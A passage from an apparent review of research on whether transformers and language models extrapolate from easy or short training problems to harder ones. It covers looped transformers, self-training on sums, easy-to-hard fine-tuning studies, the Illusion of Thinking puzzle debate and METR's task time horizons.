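During training, the network runs for exactly the number of iterations each example requires and is trained only on the final answer, not on the intermediate steps. But the answer for a 4-bit string has to be right after four iterations and the answer for a 5-bit string after five, so a block that does the same useful step every time fits all the examples. Like Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall, the looped transformer receives the original input again at every iteration. After training, the user can set the number of iterations or choose the iteration whose output has the highest confidence.

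Fan and colleagues report that looped transformers extrapolated to longer inputs better than the alternatives they tested. The method is more general than special embeddings for digits, since the same design handles parity, copying and addition. However, it requires a task with a known iterative solution, because each training example must include the number of steps in that solution.

There is some evidence that looped transformers do repeat one step. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) trained them to follow chains of relations in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about entities, with inputs up to length 12. The transformer's attention moved along the chain one hop at a time and continued past the twelfth position. On inputs of length 20, replacing the fourteenth hop's input state cut the share of correct hops to 9.4%. The transformer was therefore using that state to find the next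 entity, at a position it had never trained on.

*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) also found that looped attention beat single-pass attention on artificial-language sequences longer than those in training. The training data included simple sequences, but these were rare or absent in the longer test sets. Because the test sequences were both longer and less simple, total accuracy cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

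### Training on the model's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, start from the observation that a model trained on n-digit sums often gets some (n + 1)-digit sums right. They use its answers to these slightly harder problems as new training data. For reversed addition, the procedure was as follows:

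1. Train a transformer with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. Let it answer 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than any so far.
3. Add these answers to the training data without checking them, and train for another 1,500 steps.
4. Return to step 2.

The model was nearly perfect up to 100 digits. In a similar experiment, a model that started with strings of at most 10 symbols could copy strings of more than 120 symbols after about 100 rounds.

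Multiplication and finding paths in mazes were harder. Wrong answers entered the training data, and each new model learned from them and made more mistakes, until the method failed. Lee and colleagues prevented this by filtering the answers by length or by majority vote. Neither filter needs the correct solution, but a majority vote cannot catch a mistake that most answers share.

Whether this counts as algorithmic extrapolation depends on whether the training set includes the model's own answers. The researchers supplied correct solutions only up to 16 digits, but the final model had also trained on its own answers to sums of almost 100 digits, so it never had to extrapolate by more than about one digit at a time. Reaching 100 digits takes about 84 rounds, which add 4.2 million sums to the original 2 million. A model that has to solve a much harder problem without further training can't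 learn from sums of intermediate length in this way.

Lee and colleagues argue that their approach is more general than earlier ones because it uses a standard transformer without position encodings. They point out that special encodings and index hints are often incompatible with the way developers train large language models, and that it is unclear how far they would transfer to general use. Their method still depends on some knowledge of the task, since the addition result used reversed digits and the multiplication examples included intermediate steps. The researchers also had to raise the difficulty gradually, because a badly chosen schedule could make training collapse, and this required a measure of difficulty that matches how hard the problems are for the model. For multiplication they used the length of the longer number. Multiplying a 6-digit number by a 1-digit number therefore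 counts as harder than multiplying two 5-digit numbers, because a model trained on at most 5 digits has had no examples with 6-digit numbers.

### A comparison across many tasks

Most of these experiments concern addition and a few other tasks, often with a design chosen to suit them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared a much wider range of tasks to check the predictions of seven theories about transformers. They used three notions of success.

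The first notion is learning at a given size. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with RoPE on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples. The second notion is length generalisation. Here each model trained on 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 and had to succeed at every tested size up to 256. The 27 designs tested combined three model sizes with nine position encodings. Both experiments used five random seeds for each setting. The third notion is whether existing language models can solve the tasks, at sizes from 8 to 128, without training on them.

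For most tasks, Altabaa and colleagues corrected the accuracy a for guessing, as (a − b) / (1 − b), where b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Success meant a corrected accuracy of at least 90%, which is 95% before the correction if two answers are equally likely. The table shows the results for the small transformers:

| Task | Learned at size 256 | Extrapolated from 32 to 256 |
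|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number of ones odd? | No | No |
| The same at two fixed positions | Yes | Yes |
| Which symbol followed the last earlier copy of this one? | Yes | Yes |
| The same lookup two or three times in a row | No | No |
| One type of bracket, nested at most 4 deep | Yes | No |
| One type of bracket, any depth | No | Yes |
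| Two types of bracket, nested at most 4 deep | Yes | No |
| Two types of bracket, any depth | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |
| Is there an edge between two nodes of a graph? | No | No |
| Is there a path between them? | No | No |

In the bracket tasks, the model reads a correctly nested string and has to name all the symbols that could legally come next at every position. With nesting at most 4 deep, transformers learned the task at every length up to 256 when trained at that length, but no design extrapolated to 256 from shorter strings. A good i.i.d. score at 256 therefore shows that a transformer can do the task at that length, but not that it would have learned the rule from short examples.

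With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, the result was reversed. The transformers trained on strings of 128 or more pairs failed at those sizes, while one trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded up to 256. These models are not directly comparable, because the successful one had no position encoding apart from a start-of-string marker, and the others used RoPE. It was also the only one of 135 runs to succeed, so the result comes from one seed of one design.

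The strict scoring may exaggerate the failures on bracket strings. A string with 256 pairs counts as correct only if the model is right at all 513 positions. A model that is right at 99.9% of positions, with independent errors, would get about 60% of these strings right.

C-RASP, the counting language from the theory of length generalisation, correctly predicted 13 of the 16 extrapolation outcomes, more than any of the other six theories. Two of its three misses are the bracket tasks with limited depth. For one type of bracket, Yang and colleagues give a short program that checks that between 0 and 4 brackets are open at every position. The theorem of Huang and colleagues implies that an idealised learner would eventually find such a rule, but ordinary training on strings of up to 32 pairs did not produce one. The third miss is the single lookup, which C-RASP cannot express because its programs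 only count. Transformers can search by content, and five of the 27 designs extrapolated on this task.

Some of the failures come from training rather than from a lack of steps or an unsuitable encoding. On 8-bit parity, the transformers' accuracy on their training examples was only 50% to 59%, although only 256 different strings exist. The recurrent networks that extrapolated to 512 bits had to output the parity at every position, so they received 32 labels per string, whereas these transformers received one. More labels might help, as they did when transformers had to search a graph for an edge. Small transformers failed at this task when they received only the final answer. When the researchers labelled every edge as a match or not and put the question before the list of edges, the transformers learned the task at most sizes, and one design extrapolated to 256 nodes.

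No position encoding worked for every task. Models with encodings based on relative distance succeeded on the single lookup, and only models without an encoding extrapolated on brackets of any depth. Models with sinusoidal encodings, which are fixed absolute encodings, extrapolated when they had to report the symbol at a given position among the first 20. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory is needed to explain which encoding suits which task. Until there is one, developers have to find out by testing on long inputs. The table counts a task as a success if any one of 135 models extrapolated, so it shows what such a search can achieve, not what a single training run would give.

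The language models did much worse than the small transformers on some tasks. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, none of the five reliably judged at size 128 whether at least half the bits were 1, although small transformers learned this easily. The language models did reliably check whether all bits were 1 and whether a graph contained a given edge. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The main exceptions were brackets and binary addition. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the unusual answer format caused the failures on brackets. Since the lengths of similar problems in GPT-5's training data are unknown, its successes may not be extrapolation.

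## Experiments that train language models on easy data and test them on hard data

A computer can generate correct answers to sums and parity problems of any length, so the researchers who trained small transformers could always check the hard cases. For many questions that people ask language models, a computer can't generate the correct answers, so people have to write or check the training answers, and they make more mistakes on harder questions. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions.

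Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model good feedback when it is hard to tell whether its answers are correct. Easy-to-hard generalisation would be one way around it. People could train a model on easy problems, where their labels are reliable, and rely on it to apply what it learned to problems they cannot check. If the model failed on those harder problems, people would have no labels with which to detect the failure.

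Researchers test the idea on hard questions with trustworthy answers and keep those answers out of training. These have to be questions that people can solve, so the results may not hold for unsolved scientific problems, as Hase and colleagues concede. The experiments also start from models already pretrained on large amounts of text, so "training on easy data" refers only to a second, much smaller round of training.

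### Easy examples that worked nearly as well as hard ones

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions and split each into easy, medium and hard groups. These are some of their splits:

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (science, mathematics and computing) | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1 or 2 reasoning steps | 4 or 5 steps |
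| GSM8K (school word problems in mathematics) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The models were taught in three ways. The first was to put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The second was to train a simple classifier on the model's internal values. The third was QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The last two used 160 examples.

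Their main measure compares three accuracies on the hard test questions, after training on easy data, on hard data and on none:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 40% without training, 50% after hard examples and 48% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain from hard ones. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of this gain on all the human measures of difficulty. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Training with QLoRA gave similar results on three of the datasets but appeared to do worse on GSM8K, whose hard problems need the most steps.

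A model can have a high ratio and still get most hard questions wrong, as in the example above. The comparison also uses only a small amount of hard data, so it shows that a few easy examples can replace a few hard ones, but not what thousands of correctly labelled hard examples would add.

Easy data can be the better choice when hard data is expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and found that spending a given budget on easy examples more often gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard examples. On MMLU, training on easy examples also gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

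The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college test questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Because ten third-grade questions cannot teach a model college physics, Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining, perhaps by encouraging the model to give true answers, and that this works about equally well at every level of difficulty. To test whether the examples merely showed the model the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone could not explain the results.

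### Reward models trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator, or reward model, to judge a language model's solutions. They trained it on easy problems, where they assumed that human supervision is generally good, and then used it on harder problems in two ways. In re-ranking, the language model generates several solutions and the evaluator picks the best. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores serve as rewards for training the language model.

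According to Kordi and colleagues, this work found that fine-tuning a language model on easy data does not necessarily improve its performance on harder problems, but that training a reward model on easy data can. One plausible reason is that a step in a long solution may be no harder to check than a step in a short one.

Re-ranking works only if the language model at least occasionally produces a correct solution. If it solves a hard problem in 10% of independent attempts, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct solution, which a perfect evaluator would select. A large gain from re-ranking may therefore come from an ability that the language model already had.

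### Ranking questions by the answers of thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues challenged these optimistic results in November 2025. They argued that school grades and similar human measures are a poor guide to how hard a question is for a language model, and ranked the questions by difficulty using item response theory instead.

This theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β on the same scale. In the one-parameter version that Kordi and colleagues used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

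P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Two models and two questions give these probabilities:

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Hard question (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |
| Stronger model (θ = 1) | 88% | 27% |

The models' abilities and the questions' difficulties are both unknown, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues took these answers from a public leaderboard of language models. For ARC, they used about 6.6 million answers, from 5,611 models on 1,170 questions.

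If every model attempts every question, the one-parameter version ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates. More complex versions also allow for lucky guesses, or for some questions separating strong and weak models more sharply than others. Kordi and colleagues tried several of these and found them less reliable. One put questions in the middle of the difficulty scale even though no model could answer them correctly. The simple ranking barely changed when only a quarter of the models were used.

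Difficulty for models correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, as described earlier. Even the better measures did not work consistently. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 with difficulty for models on MATH, a set of competition problems, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest):

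| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per bin, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, highest level only | 1,324 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 1,203 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories | 756 | 76 |

They used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. They fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on a single bin and tested the model on the other nine. The baseline was the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

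Training helped most on bins close to the training bin. On more distant bins, the gain shrank and could turn into a loss. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the largest Qwen model did well on neighbouring bins after training on the easiest one, but quickly got worse from bin 5 upwards. Training on hard data could also hurt performance on easy data, as training on the hardest BBH questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

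On ARC, training changed accuracy very little in any difficulty bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between levels, but the Llama models mostly did not. Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard data alone gives consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

The design may have made transfer look weaker than it is. Most bins are small. Kordi and colleagues excluded two other datasets from their main results because bins of fewer than 55 examples were too small to learn from, and the MuSR bins are not much larger. They also limited answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could have cut off correct solutions to long problems.

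Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the way the training solutions are written may be one of them. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did worse than before. To reduce this problem, they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by language models.

### Reinforcement learning on easier mathematics

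Recent work on easy-to-hard generalisation often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely. If all eight are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

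Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, used this method on four topics from MATH, whose problems have official levels from 1 to 5. They trained small Qwen2.5 models either on levels 1 to 3 or on all five levels, after a short phase of ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

| Parameters | Trained on levels 1 to 3 | Trained on levels 1 to 5 |
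|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | About 47% | About 47% |

Leaving out the hard problems helped the middle model even on hard test problems. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.0% at level 4 and from 12.5% to 14.9% at level 5. The shorter training does not explain the gain, because training on a random sample from all levels, equal in size to the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full set.

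This result is only limited support for training on easy data. Yadav and colleagues think the small models almost never solved the hardest training problems, so these mostly added noise. If so, easy data worked better because the models could not use the hard data. About 85% of the level 5 problems remained unsolved. Yadav and colleagues expect the result to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more. They also gave larger rewards for solving harder problems, which may have made training on all levels less stable.

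Pikus and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. Kordi and colleagues report that Pikus's group also used GRPO and found that training on the hardest examples worked best. Whether hard problems help probably depends on how often the model can solve them before training.

Yadav and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on MATH problems with numerical answers. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% after training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and 39.0% after training on all levels. The smallest model did worse with GSM8K, scoring 16.3%, compared with 22.1% with levels 1 to 3 and 20.2% with all levels. GSM8K answers are numbers, so part of the benefit of GSM8K for the larger models may come from practice with the answer format.

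### Puzzles deeper than those in training

A level 5 problem may need an unfamiliar idea instead of more steps. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles and controlled the number of steps directly. In one kind of puzzle, each step uses the result of the previous one. For example, if Ana has 5 apples, Ben has 3 more than Ana, and Cara has 2 fewer than Ben, finding how many Cara has takes two steps.

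The models trained on problems with 1 to 5 steps and took tests with up to 18. The table gives accuracy before and after training with GRPO:

| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
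| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

Training on short problems clearly helped on long ones, most of all for the Llama models. Accuracy still fell as problems got longer, and it fell faster than a constant error rate per step would produce. The smallest Llama model solved 90% of the five-step problems and 60% of the ten-step problems. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would have solved 81% of the ten-step problems. It therefore either made more errors per step on longer problems or had more trouble finding the right facts in them.

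In a second kind of puzzle, the model has to add up many quantities at once. The training problems had 2 to 10 quantities. The smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 2% to 93% on problems with 11 quantities, and from 0% to 53% on problems with 16 to 19. In the third kind, the model has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. It was trained on puzzles with 3 to 6 characters and tested on puzzles with 7 to 10.

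Mordig and colleagues also used the same puzzles for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. Fine-tuning sometimes helped little, and on the second and third kinds of puzzle it could lower accuracy on harder problems below its level before training. The order of the training problems, including putting easy ones first, made no consistent difference with either method.

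### Plans with more steps and constraints

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on simple plans helps with complicated ones. The model has to find the shortest time in which a task can be finished when some steps can happen at once. For example, mowing a lawn requires getting the mower out (5 minutes), checking the fuel (5) and the parts (15), starting the mower (5) and mowing (60). The two checks can overlap, so the shortest time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

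Lin and colleagues represented each plan as a graph, with a node for every step and an edge for every constraint on the order of steps. They measured complexity as the total number of nodes and edges. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of at most 14 and tested them on a set that included more complex problems.

GRPO gave the best results on the complex problems. Supervised fine-tuning also helped when it used either reasoning written by a larger model or the trained model's own correct solutions, but not when it used only the final answers. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

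In this task, the models had much more trouble when the problem changed form than when it grew larger. After training on plans written as graphs or computer code, they improved little or not at all on the same kind of problem in ordinary language.

### Why the results conflict

Kordi and colleagues believe that earlier studies overestimated generalisation because they relied on human measures of difficulty. If grade level is almost unrelated to what models find hard, a "hard" group based on grade contains many questions that are easy for models, and success on it is weak evidence of generalisation. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because easy data remained effective even when they measured difficulty by models' errors. But that measure relied on a few models with 7 billion parameters, and the tested model was much larger. Neither team isolated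 the effect of the difficulty measure by training the same models on the same questions, sorted once by grade and once by item response theory.

The number of difficulty groups may also matter, since Kordi and colleagues used ten bins and Hase and colleagues only two or three groups. A coarse split could hide failures at the far end of the scale. But some of Hase and colleagues' splits covered a wide gap. For the measure based on models' errors, they trained on the easiest 30% of questions and tested on the hardest 30%, which corresponds to training on bins 0 to 2 and testing on bins 7 to 9. Both teams found weaker transfer across wider gaps, and they disagree mainly on how much transfer remains. None of these experiments varied only the number of groups.

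Reinforcement learning cannot explain why these two teams disagree, because neither used it. It could help explain why Kordi and colleagues found less transfer than the later studies. Mordig and colleagues come closest to isolating its effect, since they used the same puzzles and models for both methods and got better results on harder problems with reinforcement learning.

Even there, the two methods differ in more than one way. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to copy supplied solutions, while in reinforcement learning they learned from their own attempts. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the training examples also matters, because supervised fine-tuning worked when the examples included reasoning. The ARC examples printed in Kordi and colleagues' paper give only a letter as the answer. If they trained on such answers, their method on ARC was close to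 the version of supervised fine-tuning that failed in the planning experiment.

With another training method, the difficulty of the training problems made little difference. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had a student model write solutions while a teacher model scored each token by the probability the teacher gave it. They compared three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: ones the teacher solved in all four attempts, ones it never solved, and a random selection. The students reached nearly the same accuracy whichever set they were trained on. Training on grade-school problems still gave over 80% of the usual improvement.

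This method does not solve the supervision problem, because the teachers had already learned to solve hard mathematics. Their feedback on easy problems can pass on reasoning habits they learned elsewhere. Students also learned much more from teachers derived from the same original model.

The two sides also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues measure how close training on easy data comes to training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues measure how much a model improves on its accuracy before training. Suppose a model's accuracy on hard questions is 60% before training and 61% after training on either easy or hard data. Easy data then recovers all of the gain from hard data, but that gain is only one percentage point. This difference could reconcile the two sets of results on ARC, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin. It cannot explain the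 cases in which training on easy questions made a model worse on hard ones.

### What pretraining may already have supplied

Pretraining complicates all of these experiments. The test questions in both Hase and colleagues' and Kordi and colleagues' experiments may have appeared in the pretraining text. This is much less likely for newly generated puzzles, such as those of Mordig and colleagues.

Even when the puzzles are new, the model may still have learned to solve hard problems of the same kind during pretraining. Before any training on the puzzles, Qwen3 1.7B solved 83% of the ten-step problems, and the later training included problems of at most five steps, so the easy examples cannot explain its success at ten. The smallest Llama model's rise from 5% to 60% is better evidence of learning, but the training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

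This distinction matters a great deal for supervision when people hope to use easy examples to teach a model an ability it did not gain in pretraining, but less when they want to draw out an ability it already has.

Differences in how the models had been trained beforehand may also contribute to the disagreement between the studies. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had learned only to continue text, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. A base model may have more to gain from a few examples of how to answer questions. However, Hase and colleagues also tested a chat version of the same model and report that their results held across model families and sizes, which makes this explanation less likely.

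To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would need a language model whose pretraining text contained no problems above a known difficulty, and none of these studies had one. The small transformers trained from scratch on sums meet that condition, but they had no knowledge from pretraining that easy examples could draw out.

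## Tests of finished language models on problems of rising difficulty

Many tests of language models involve no training. The tester chooses a kind of problem whose difficulty can be adjusted, such as multiplication with a varying number of digits, and plots a finished model's accuracy as the difficulty rises. Outsiders can do this even with commercial models whose parameters and training data are secret. But they don't know how hard the training problems were, so when accuracy falls, they can't tell whether the test problems are harder than those the model was trained on.

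### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem that combine many small steps: multiplication, a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house, and an optimisation problem that one can solve by first solving smaller versions of it. The models did worse as the problems grew.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, which is 4 for two-digit numbers, 25 for five-digit numbers and 100 for ten-digit numbers. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each product wrong, it gets all of them right 96%, 78% and 37% of the time, respectively.

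Dziri and colleagues also analysed how errors accumulate when a model repeats an imperfect step. Let ε be the probability that a step spoils a correct intermediate result, and c the probability that it corrects a wrong one. After many steps, the probability of a correct result approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1%, this is 9% for c = 0.1% and 90% for c = 9%. The pessimistic conclusion that long computations almost always fail therefore depends on c being much smaller than ε. This assumption is less safe for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer and often check and revise their work.

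### Four puzzles with adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap two blocks of coloured pieces on a line by sliding and jumping | Pieces |
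| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement | Blocks |
| River Crossing | Take a group across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together | People |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which this happened, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder.

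The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly the required output can grow. To move n disks, one has to move the upper n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. With M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. The last two columns of the table assume that a model needs 10 tokens to write down a move and gets each move right with probability 99.9%:

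| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0% |

This hypothetical model is equally likely to get each move right, yet its accuracy on the whole puzzle falls sharply between 8 and 12 disks. A sudden drop on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped following the method.

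*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) found something similar in models whose training range was known. The researchers trained Mamba models, a type of recurrent network, on puzzles with up to 8 disks. At 12 disks, at least 99.75% of the tokens were right, but the share of completely correct solutions depended heavily on the random seed. Even at one token per move, an error rate of 0.25% would mean about ten mistakes in a 12-disk solution.

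### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) replied that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. Language models can only write a limited number of tokens. If the limit is 64,000 and each move takes 10, a solution for 12 disks fits, but one for 13 disks needs 81,910 tokens. The test would then mark a model wrong for not writing an answer longer than its limit.

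The answer format also affects how soon a model reaches its output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) mentions an estimate that assumes a model must give the full sequence of moves at each step. For 8 disks, rewriting the growing list after every move would require 32,640 moves instead of 255. The researchers retested the puzzle with up to 8 disks, the range in which Shojaee and colleagues had reported an almost complete collapse, and no answer was cut off. Output limits can explain failures on very large towers but are unlikely to explain those at 8 disks.

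Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. For example, six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three under the usual rules. Even a perfect solver would score 0% on such a puzzle, so these points don't measure the models' ability and have to be removed from the curve.

The reply also objected to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. A Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks takes 255 moves, and so does Checkers Jumping with 15 pieces on each side, according to the formula (n + 1)² − 1 in *LEAD* (2026). But the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, because a solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move of another disk in between. A river-crossing puzzle can have a much shorter solution that is harder to find.

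The shrinking amount of reasoning is harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking* treats it as a limit on the models' reasoning, while *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models can tell when an answer will not fit. If so, a model may stop early on a puzzle whose method it knows. The reply recommends accepting solutions in other forms. A program that prints the moves would be an obvious choice, since it is equally short for 3 disks and for 30. But a model can reproduce a textbook program without working out any moves. The program is therefore evidence that the model has the rule, but it does not test whether the model can apply the rule thousands of times, as the full list does.

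*LEAD* separates these two abilities by putting the optimal strategy in the prompt. The model has to write each move and the resulting position, so the researchers can tell whether it chose a wrong move or recorded the position incorrectly. In one version, each call gives the model only the current position and asks for a single move, and the next call starts from the position the model reported. This avoids long outputs, but if the model records a position incorrectly, later calls continue from the error because they have no earlier moves to compare the position with.

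After these corrections, it still seems that reasoning models of early 2025 failed on some solvable puzzles whose solutions were short enough to write out. Those results are too old to show where models from late 2026 would fail. GPT-5, released two months after *The Illusion of Thinking*, already solved most of the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues up to size 128 when allowed to reason, though those tasks did not include these puzzles.

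### What the training data may have contained

The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a short program can print the solution for any number of disks. The usual version has only one starting position and one shortest solution for each number of disks. A developer could easily have included all the solutions up to 12 disks in the training data, on purpose or by collecting web pages that contain them.

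The same test result can therefore mean different things:

| Result at 10 disks | Training included 10-disk solutions | Training stopped at 5 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Memorisation or ordinary generalisation | Algorithmic extrapolation |
| Failure | An unreliable model within its training range | A failure to extrapolate |

An outside tester knows the size of each test problem but not which sizes the model was trained on. Plotting accuracy against problem size does not help much to identify the training range. Accumulating errors can cause a sharp drop at a size that was common in training, and the curve can continue smoothly past the largest training size if the model has learned the rule.

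Renaming the disks or rewording the rules makes it harder for a model to reproduce a memorized answer, but it does not show how many steps the training problems required. Reinforcement learning makes that number harder to judge, because a developer can automatically generate practice problems that may never have appeared on a public web page.

### METR's time horizon

Most paid work has no obvious size, unlike a puzzle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicted whether a model succeeded. The METR researchers also thought that models often struggle more with combining many actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single one, which makes the test relevant to algorithmic extrapolation.

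Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that professionals attempt most of the tasks and that METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write this curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

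where P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The number h is the 50% time horizon, since P = 1/2 when t = h. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, taken from METR's data. These two values give β = 0.59 and the following curve:

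| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The decline is much more gradual than in the Tower of Hanoi. If the model had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours instead of 70 minutes. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

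Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, using item response theory and a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line assumption. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

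METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing setup in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

### The upper limit of the time horizon

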